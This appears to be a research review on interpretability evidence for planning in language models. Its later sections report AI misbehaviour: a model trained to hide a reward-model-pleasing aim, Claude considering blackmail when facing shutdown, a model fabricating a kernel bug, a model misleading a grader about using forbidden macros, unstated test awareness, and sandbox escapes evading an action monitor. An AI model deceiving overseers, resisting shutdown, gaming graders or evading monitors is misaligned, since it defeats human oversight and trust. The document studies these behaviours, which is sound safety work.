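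The researchers used the Jacobian lens to rank words at the last token of the prompt. The three results of the calculation, 21, 42 and 49, did not appear in the first third of the network. They then rose in the ranking together but reached the top in the order of the calculation. The number 21 reached it at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

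Three dependent steps therefore fit in one pass, but the last result appears close to the final layer. We can't infer a general limit from this, since other calculations may use the layers more efficiently, and the lens may show a value later than the model first computes it. There must still be a limit, and reading more tokens doesn't remove it, because attention carries information only upward through the layers. Extra tokens let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. The model can extend the chain by writing out an intermediate result, which it then reads in at the first layer.

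Extra computation done in parallel can still help. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post on LessWrong, describes a test in which Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler before the answer, such as "Filler: 1 2 3", a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Earlier studies had found no such benefit in models released before 2024.

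Opus 4.5's improvement with filler tokens may be the clearest sign of pre-caching in a large language model. Predicting that "4" follows "1 2 3" doesn't require the maths problem, so any work the model does on the problem at those tokens can only serve the later answer. In multiplication experiments, Wu and colleagues also found signs that the use of filler tokens depends on pre-caching, and they suggest that myopic models may be unable to benefit from them. But the improvement in Opus 4.5 doesn't show what the model computes during the filler. It could be preparing parts of the calculation or just processing the problem again, and neither would require it to have chosen an answer yet.

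## Do objectives stated in the prompt determine what a model plans?

The prompt for the carrot couplet begins with "A rhyming couplet:", as do the prompts that Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui gave to open-weight models. None of these studies tested the same first line without that request, so they can't show whether a model that prepares a rhyme at the newline does so because the prompt asked for one.

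A stated objective could affect planning in three ways. It could make the model plan a word that it would otherwise have chosen only when it reached that word's position. It could supply the target, as when a user asks for a sentence that ends in "telescope". Or it could select one target from several that the model might have planned anyway, such as "rabbit" and "habit". Each possibility needs separate evidence, because a model could, for instance, keep a required word ready until the end of a sentence without being able to choose between targets.

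### Does a request for a rhyme switch planning on?

The most suggestive evidence is the "-ight" feature in Gemma 2 9B. It is typically active at the newline after a couplet's first line, when a rhyme is still needed, but not after the second. The feature's direction also affects what Gemma writes. After the line "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", Maar and colleagues steered the model at the newline, away from a similar feature for "-eep" words and toward the "-ight" feature. The second line then ended in an "-ight" word in 832 of 1,000 attempts, as in "For dreams that vanished in the lonely, darkest night".

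Both newlines come under the same heading, though, so the stated objective is the same at both, and only the amount of the couplet left to write differs. After a finished couplet, Gemma tends to add a remark such as "Let me know if you'd like more!", which doesn't need an "-ight" word. That may be why the feature is inactive there. A useful control would be to put the same first line in a story or a letter and check whether the feature is still active at the line break.

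The request alone isn't enough to make a model plan at the newline. Llama 3.1 8B received the same heading, but its own "-ight" feature isn't active there.

Ma and Rui suggest that models form such representations selectively, when the text has to rhyme, because probes looking about eight tokens ahead did far better on couplets than on ordinary text. But these texts differ in more than the request. The first line of a couplet already narrows the last word to one family of rhymes, whereas the eighth token of an ordinary passage may be a comma. A probe that picked up only the sound of "fright" would do better on couplets even without the heading.

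Neel Nanda's group came closer to testing what switches planning on. They steered Qwen 3.6 27B against tokens such as "song" and "poem", which changed how the model represented the kind of text it was reading without changing the text itself. The model then rhymed less reliably.

How early a request takes effect may also depend on training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a Claude model with the base model Anthropic trained it from. In seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of an item from some category without revealing it yet. In the trained model, the item it later named already ranked at or near the top of the Jacobian lens output while the model was still reading the request, but this was usually not the case in the base model.

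High ranks are easy to reach on this measure because it takes the item's best rank anywhere in the user's message, and the lens often shows many members of a category together. When Claude read lists of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens within the first few words, including words Claude hadn't read yet. A high rank may mean only that the item's category is active. But the base model read the same requests, so this doesn't easily explain the difference between the models.

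### An answer the user suggests

The clearest case of a prompt supplying a target is a maths problem. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

The attribution graph for the digit "8" shows where this value came from:

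1. Features for "4" get their input from the user's suggested answer.
2. Features for "5" get theirs from the problem and from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5" in Haiku's own response.
3. The "5" leads to features for dividing by 5. Together with the "4", these activate features that represent 4 / 5 giving 0.8.
4. Those features activate others that make the model write "8".

So Haiku ran the multiplication in reverse. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. Suppressing any group of features in the circuit also weakened the groups that depended on it.

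The value 0.8 is not suspicious in itself. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The better evidence comes from comparing this case with two others and from changing the answer that the user suggests:

| Case | Problem | What the graph shows | Result when the user suggests another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | √0.64 | Haiku finds the square root of 64 | Still the correct answer |
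| Made up | cos(23423), with no suggested answer | No sign of a calculation, although Haiku says it used a calculator | Does not apply |
| Worked backward | cos(23423), with a suggested answer | Haiku divides the suggested answer by 5 | Reasoning that leads to the new suggestion |

Haiku seems to make up a cosine when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer, and to work backward from the user's answer when it does. A suggested answer doesn't always have this effect, since Haiku kept to the correct answer on the square root problem, despite some second-guessing. This evidence comes from only a few hand-picked prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the graph for the made-up cosine might be missing a calculation. Haiku may also have made a more educated guess that the graph doesn't show, since the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

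The backward case is a clearer example of backward planning than "like a starving rabbit". "Like" could begin many good lines, but Haiku wrote 0.8 because of the 4 that comes after it. Nainani and colleagues' criteria don't cover this case, because they exclude a later token that already appears in the prompt. That rule makes sense for studies of whether a model chooses its own target. Here the user provides the target, and the evidence of planning is what Haiku does to reach it.

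The case is less convincing as evidence that *objectives* determine plans. The stated task was to calculate the answer, and the suggestion was a remark about what someone else had got. Haiku took its target from the remark instead of calculating the answer. The graph can't show why Haiku attended to the remark, because the method treats attention as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints may be involved.

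Maar and colleagues interpret earlier experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in much the same way. When a prompt biased models toward a wrong answer, they often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues infer that the models must have been considering the answer before they wrote the reasoning. Haiku's graph also helps explain how the suggested answer can determine a particular step.

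### Instructions to think about something

A stronger test of control is to give a model the same text with different instructions. Gurnee and colleagues did this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "orange", and sometimes "lemon", in the middle layers. When they told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the lens showed the rest of "crookedly".

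They repeated this with several kinds of instruction, each in five to eight wordings, and counted how often the target reached the top of the lens at any layer and any copied token:

| What the prompt contains | How often the target reached the top |
|---|---|
| No instruction and no mention of the target | Almost never |
| A mention of the target, with no instruction | Most trials |
| An instruction to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than with a mention |
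| An instruction not to think about it | About as often as with a mention |
| A statement that it is irrelevant to the task | Much less often than with a mention, but more than almost never |

Most of the effect of an instruction to concentrate therefore comes from naming the concept. The drop when the prompt calls the concept irrelevant is better evidence of control, because a mention alone would have had the opposite effect. Telling the model not to think about the concept doesn't produce the same drop, so the model's control depends on the wording as well as on what the user wants. Wording mattered even more when the model had to count the characters in each line of a text. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording.

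Control also fails in other ways. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept appeared near the top of the lens in nearly every trial. The word "damn" did so in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% in the base model. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as the model registering its own failure, but they haven't ruled out that the instruction itself produces them. A second task can also interfere. The answer to the arithmetic problem reached the top five in 95% of trials without a second task, but in only 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept.

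An instruction may also change only some of a model's representations. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python. This made "python" much more prominent in the lens, but a separate probe for Python code barely responded, although it responded strongly to real Python. So the instruction seems to add a concept without changing how the model represents the code.

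These results show that a prompt can put a concept into the model's activations and partly keep it out, which a stated objective would have to do to control a plan. This is not yet planning, because the model never writes "orange" and copies the same sentence whatever concept is in its activations.

### The same passage under different questions

In another experiment, the instruction did affect what the lens showed before the model answered. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the lens showed no form of the word "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and the lens had already shown that word or a related one at three positions in the passage.

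The passage was identical both times, so the difference must come from the question. The same happened with verb tense and four other properties, including British spelling and tone. The model used the property under both questions, for example by continuing a passage in British spelling with "colour". It therefore recognises the property in either case, and the question affects whether the property's *name* becomes prominent.

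This is close to forward planning, because a word the model will write later appears early under one objective and not under the other. But the evidence comes from six examples, and nobody edited the word to see whether the answer changed. The naming question also mentions parts of speech, which could bring up "adjective" by association. A question that mentioned parts of speech but asked for something else would test this.

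Gurnee and colleagues did make edits in a related experiment. They took eight passages, each in one language, and exchanged the language's lens direction for another's while the model read a question about the passage. After a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
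| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for all these tasks, so a researcher who only read the activations would have missed that the model uses the name for some tasks and not for others. In the line-wrapping experiment, by contrast, numbers appeared in the lens only when a question needed them, including when the question asked only for the first letter of the line length. The model never wrote the number in that case, but changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed its answer from "F" to "S".

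These edits are good evidence that the prompt determines which information the model uses. They are weaker evidence about planned targets, because the edited information is a step toward an answer that the model produces almost immediately.

### Opposite objectives for the same sentence

An experiment in the same paper on naming and avoiding a concept comes closest to directly testing whether an objective selects the target. The prompt contained a sentence that implied a country, for instance by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either the country the sentence described or one it did *not* describe. Gurnee and colleagues kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied answer with a probability of at least 85% when asked for it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

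They then removed the direction for the implied concept, here "France". Removing it in later layers made the model less likely to write "France" under both instructions, as we would expect if the direction promotes the word there. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's answers when it was told to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to write "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the direction for another concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

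The model thus seems to use an early representation of "France" to avoid outputting "France", which complicates any test based on reading activations. If a user asks for a line that doesn't rhyme and a rhyming word is still active at the newline, the request may have had no effect, or the model may be using the word to avoid the rhyme. Distinguishing these explanations requires editing the activations and observing how the output changes.

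But each answer here is a single word right after the question, so the experiment can't meet either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

### Repeat or switch

The A/B experiment shows an objective more directly. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. They told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch before answering with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. The prompt included both strategies, so the lens wasn't simply repeating the prompt's words.

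The model chose A when happy and B when sad. When the researchers removed the directions for one strategy and inserted those for the other, both choices reversed. The model apparently selects a strategy, then uses it to pick the letter.

This is one example with an edit in each direction, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report how often the edit works on other prompts. The two prompts also report different outcomes but share the same objective, which seems to be to repeat whatever led to happiness. Gurnee and colleagues could test whether the objective selects the strategy by keeping the happy outcome and telling the model to seek sadness. As in the naming test, the target is the very next token.

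A prompt can also contain conflicting objectives. In one of the paper's test cases, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a reward function that favored even numbers, and when the user then asked for a random odd number, it answered 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", apparently in the same scenario, and Opus switched to odd numbers. That edit comes closest to changing the objective itself, although here too the model answers immediately.

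Kortukov and colleagues studied another such conflict, in which the data for one task contained an instruction to do a second task. They used linear probes to estimate the chance of this and two other kinds of behaviour, with an average error that was typically 10 to 20 percentage points. The estimates help predict behaviour, but they don't show that a representation of either instruction controls which task the model does. Outcomes also varied between runs of the same prompt, so a stated objective can leave the target partly undecided until the model has started writing.

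### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies gives a model the same opening line under different objectives and then tests a target several words ahead. There may be no published experiment that does, though existing methods would be enough to run one.

Gemma 3 27B is a good choice of model, because replacing its activation at the newline changes its rhymes. Each prompt would give an instruction and then the same first line, such as Ma and Rui's "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". The instructions would come in pairs:

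- End the next line with "door", not "street" / end it with "street", not "door".
- Make the next line rhyme / make sure it doesn't rhyme.
- Make it rhyme without using "night" / make it rhyme without using "light".

The "door" and "street" pair controls for the effect of merely mentioning a word, because both instructions contain the same words and differ only in the words' roles. Half of the prompts should put the forbidden word first, in case the model favours whichever word comes first. Another set should mention both words without asking for either, and a further set should present the first line as prose with no request. The instructions in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that the newline is at the same position. The experiment would need many more first lines and word pairs than Ma and Rui used, and should use only instructions that the model usually follows.

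Researchers should read the activations at the newline, before the model has written any of the second line. They should test any probe on words and first lines it wasn't trained on. They could also look for features whose direction promotes the target word, which is part of Nainani and colleagues' definition of planning.

The main edit would copy the newline's activation from the "door" run into the "street" run. If the edit doesn't change the word that ends the line, the model might still be getting that word from the instruction, which it can attend to. So the researchers should also block attention from the second line to the instruction and the first line, leaving the newline as the only earlier token it can attend to. If the line still ends in the right word, the newline's activation must encode the target. As controls, they could copy the newline's activation from a run with the same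 instruction in different words, which should change nothing, and from an unrelated prompt.

Finally, they would run Maar and colleagues' regeneration test without the instruction, the first line or the last few words of the second line. If the model still reaches "door" more often than after lines written for "street", the earlier words must have prepared for it. For the "door" and "street" pair, the main hypotheses predict different results:

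| Hypothesis | Target at the newline | Copying the newline from the other run | Words before the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model looks back at the instruction near the end | May be readable | No change | Only the last few favour the target |
| Mentioning a word is enough to activate it | Both words equally readable | No change | Neither word favoured early on |
| The objective selects a target in advance | The requested word more readable | Line ends in the other word | Lead up to the other word after the edit |

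The rhyming pair of prompts would test whether asking for a rhyme causes the model to plan one. If it does, "-ight" features should be less active at the newline in the prose run, and copying the newline activations from the "rhyme" run into the prose run should make it rhyme. If those features are active even when the user has asked for no rhyme, researchers could test what they do by removing them. If the model then rhymes more often, the features were helping it avoid a rhyme, as its representation of "France" seemed to help it avoid naming France.

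### Likely text or a pursued objective?

Even if the experiment shows that the objective selects the target, a sceptic could say that the prompt only changes which text is likely. In the training data, a line under the heading "A rhyming couplet:" usually comes before a line that rhymes, and a request for a last word usually comes before a sentence that ends in it. A model that has learned these patterns may represent "door" early because "door" is likely to come later. On this view, Haiku's 0.8 is the number that best fits a text in which multiplying by 5 gives 4.

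This reading is compatible with planning, since a model can prepare a likely word in advance and use it to choose the words before it. The disagreement is about whether the model also represents the objective separately from the target and can use that objective to find a target in a new situation.

The Jacobian lens can't decide this. When a question makes "adjective" a likely answer, both readings predict that the word will appear.

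A more informative test would put an obstacle in the model's way. Researchers could let the model start a line that should end in "door", then insert words that make "door" an awkward ending. If the model adds a phrase to get back to "door", it is doing more than continuing with whatever fits locally. Hints of this already appear in Haiku's "gremlin green" and in the Qwen3 models that sometimes still wrote the intended noun after the wrong article.

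But behaviour alone can't fully separate the readings. People who have to end a sentence with "door" also work around obstacles, and a sufficiently good model of what they write would do the same. Evidence about the mechanism could go further. For many first lines *x*, researchers could record the newline's activation *h* with a request to rhyme and with a request not to, and average the difference:

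*d* = average over *x* of [ *h*(*x*, "rhyme") − *h*(*x*, "don't rhyme") ]

They would then add *d* at the newline after a first line that wasn't used to compute the average, in a prompt that contains no request. If *d* contains only the rhymes that were common in the original lines, it should push every new line toward those sounds. If it represents the objective of rhyming, its effect should depend on the word that ends the first line, giving "-ick" words after "brick" and "-ain" words after "pain", with earlier words that lead up to them. This second result would be hard to explain as a push toward particular likely words.

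The A/B experiment allows a simpler test. The series of choices ended in A, so inserting "switch" led to B. If the series ended in B instead, the same edit should lead to A. An edit that merely made B more likely would lead to B again.

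## Does this planning show that a model pursues lasting goals?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the carrot couplet and the cosine problem that Claude 3.5 Haiku works backward from "longer-term goals" and uses them to choose its words. It is a short step from there to the idea that models have goals of their own. The argument would run like this:

1. Models represent a later word or answer internally and choose earlier words that lead up to it.
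2. Choosing steps for where they lead is planning, and planning serves a goal.
3. Models therefore have goals.
4. Because the planning takes place in activations, those goals could be hidden, and they could persist.

This planning doesn't show that a model pursues lasting goals. Some models do plan over short distances, and their plans serve a goal in a modest sense, as when Haiku plans "rabbit" to complete a rhyme. But the goal in the couplet is a word, and once Haiku has written it, there is nothing left to pursue. "Goal" means something different when people worry about a model avoiding shutdown, because that goal would have to guide the model in many different situations.

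"Hidden" is also ambiguous. Every activation is hidden in the sense that it doesn't appear in the text, but that doesn't mean the model is concealing what it is doing. Nothing in the rhyme experiments suggests that Haiku is concealing the planned word "rabbit".

### What a new conversation inherits

A model holds a planned word in its activations, which don't carry over to an unrelated conversation. An agent that saves notes can pass a plan to a later conversation, but only as text that people can read.

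The targets researchers have found are words, answers and short strategies such as "switch", and many come from the prompt. This fits the view of a model as a *policy*, a rule that turns each context into probabilities for the next token. On this view, Haiku works toward "rabbit" in one context and toward 4 in another, and the two need not serve any further aim.

A model could still have a lasting aim even though its activations are lost, because its weights carry over. If the weights lead it to form the same aim whenever a certain kind of situation arises, it can recompute that aim each time. The chess network Leela keeps no memory of earlier games, yet it looks ahead to find strong moves in every game because training built that into its weights. Evidence that a language model plans rhymes can't show whether it has a lasting aim, since models with and without a hidden aim could plan the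 rhyme "rabbit" in exactly the same way.

### A model trained to have a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a lasting goal involving reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. They first trained it on made-up documents about a study of biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the study lists 52 biases, and further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

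The model also began to act on biases it had never practised, including new ones described in the prompt. For example, after writing a poem the user had requested, it added a verse about the poem itself. The model seems to have learned something more general than 47 separate habits, close to doing whatever reward models rate highly.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this aim with a transcoder and found a feature for reward-model biases. In ordinary text it responded almost only to passages about the made-up study. But it was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the topic, and in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same requests without the dialogue format. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

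| Request | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to call the emergency number 9-1-1 | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

This is good evidence that training can put an aim into the weights, that nearly any conversation with the assistant can activate it, and that the aim affects what the model does. The policy view is still partly right, because the aim depends on the dialogue format. But people nearly always use an assistant in that format, so the aim persists in practice.

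In a third example, it is hard to tell whether the model was pursuing a goal or following a habit. When the user asked for the best ingredient to add to a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, and suppressing them changed it to "vegetables". But most of the support for "chocolate" came from general cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training had directly rewarded chocolate in recipes, and the model had apparently learned to mention it without reference to reward models.

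The experiment doesn't show that the model *plans* to please reward models. The graph for the extra verse starts from its first word, "And", and shows the bias features and poetry features together activating features for adding something to a finished text. The model could be responding to a cue, with no later target involved. So there is evidence of planning in the carrot couplet and of a lasting aim in the hidden-goal model, but not of both in the same case. Researchers could look for a case where the bias features select a target, such as the advice to vote, early in a response and the model then steers an unrelated answer toward it.

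Marks and colleagues' model also can't tell us how often ordinary training produces hidden aims, since they set out to create one.

### Strategies that Claude models don't state

More recent work has looked for unspoken strategies in models that nobody trained to have a hidden aim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario. The model, acting as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that day. The lens shows "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" as the model reads about the affair, "threat" and "survival" when it reads about the shutdown, and "leverage", "threatening" and "solution" just before it begins to respond.

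The researchers interpret this as the model considering coercion. But the emails contain a story about blackmail, and the same words would probably be active in a model that only understood the story. The lens doesn't distinguish between an option the model is considering and one it expects a character to take. In 180 unedited runs, the model never attempted blackmail.

Cases where the model did deceive someone are more informative. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before any word about deception appeared in its text. "Fake" stayed prominent while the model went back and forth between fabricating the bug and trying again honestly.

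Here an unspoken strategy does seem to accompany the act, though a single transcript without an edit can't show that the strategy caused the act. Even if it did, the strategy served the task in the prompt, which was to find a bug. The case shows that a model can deceive people to pursue an aim it was given a few minutes earlier, so a model without lasting goals would not necessarily be safe.

Timing can help separate a plan from a reaction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Their autoencoder's explanations referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so they think Opus noticed the mismatch but didn't plan to deceive. An attribution graph supports this by showing that Opus relied mainly on an answer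 it had computed while reading the question.

The Jacobian lens gave a more suspicious reading in what appears to be the same scenario, showing "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. But the system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user, and the researchers attribute the word to that description.

In a training transcript, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro despite instructions prohibiting macros, and added a line to its code claiming it hadn't. The autoencoder's explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which the model never mentioned in its text. Concern about graders could plausibly be a lasting goal, because some kind of grader is present throughout reinforcement learning. But autoencoders sometimes invent details, and one transcript doesn't show that the same concern guides the model elsewhere.

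### Suspicion of being tested

In the blackmail scenario, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words throughout the text and ran the scenario another 180 times. Sonnet said it was being tested in 3% of these runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of them (7%).

The suspicion helped keep Sonnet from blackmail, but it was not the main reason, since the model still refused in the large majority of edited runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. The 13 attempts also fit both readings. Training may have given Sonnet a weak aim of avoiding shutdown that its other values usually override, or the scenario may make blackmail a likely next event once the model takes the story to be real. A lasting aim should also show up in situations that don't resemble a thriller, for instance as a preference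 for options that happen to keep the model running.

Models can suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the explanation for any of those tokens indicated that the model suspected a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated its suspicion. The rate for real coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations that were about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model toward or away from suspicion, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But it isn't calibrated, and in the blackmail scenario it detected less awareness than the model openly stated, because 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a long response.

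The numbers are higher for newer models, though they come from a different measure. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, a judge concluded that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

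A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a belief about its present situation, not a goal, but it weakens the evidence against hidden goals. If the model behaves well partly because of that suspicion, its good behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates "pervasive" from "context-dependent" misalignment, a distinction much like the one between an aim in the weights and a policy that depends on context. It rates undetected severe pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, based partly on the company's own alignment assessment, and lists undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations.

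### Why weak planning in Qwen3 is limited reassurance

Hanna and Ameisen worry that planning could help a model with *scheming*, which means working toward a secret goal. Researchers who have induced scheming in experiments caught it by reading the models' written reasoning, and a model that could plan well without writing anything down might escape that check. This concern is more careful than the argument that planning implies goals, because it holds only that planning would make scheming more effective and harder to detect, not that planning creates the secret goal.

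They found little complex planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and call the ability "nascent". That is good evidence about how those models handle rhymes and grammar, but there are several reasons not to extend it to the leading models of late 2026. Planning improved with size in their experiments, which suggests that larger models plan more. Qwen3-14B was also too weak for some of the tasks that matter most, such as fitting a chain of thought to an answer chosen in advance, which Claude 3.5 Haiku had already done. Newer models may also have had more of the reinforcement learning that could strengthen planning.

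There is also direct evidence that newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published new measurements on 2 December 2026. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a student good at competition maths about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

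The result means that weak hidden planning in a 14-billion-parameter model can't be used as an upper limit for current models. It doesn't show what the model computes on the way to its answer, and a model can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning and still not be planning toward a secret aim.

### Can monitors detect unspoken plans?

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

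Written reasoning is one of the main things monitors read. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, the researchers told the models to do this, so the test shows that models can do it, but not how often they do.

Planning research suggests also looking for lasting goals in a model's activations before it starts to respond. In the hidden-goal model, the features that pointed to the goal were active at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" at that token even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden goal. AI agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder could work out why the model behaved oddly without seeing any of its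 training data.

Finding words like "fake" and "secretly" with the lens doesn't prove that a model has an aim. The lens showed these words at the start of ordinary coding answers in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. But the words were already prominent after the model had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may have begun as knowledge of the topic.

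Failing to find signs of lasting goals doesn't prove that a model has none. An autoencoder for a layer near the middle of the hidden-goal model revealed its general aim, but one for a layer two-thirds of the way through revealed only individual biases. The Jacobian lens may miss misbehaviour that has become automatic with practice. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their own method found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

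Monitors can also watch what a model does. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. A plan with many steps produces actions that a monitor can observe, even if the model never writes the plan down, so hidden planning is hardest to catch when a few ordinary-looking actions are enough.
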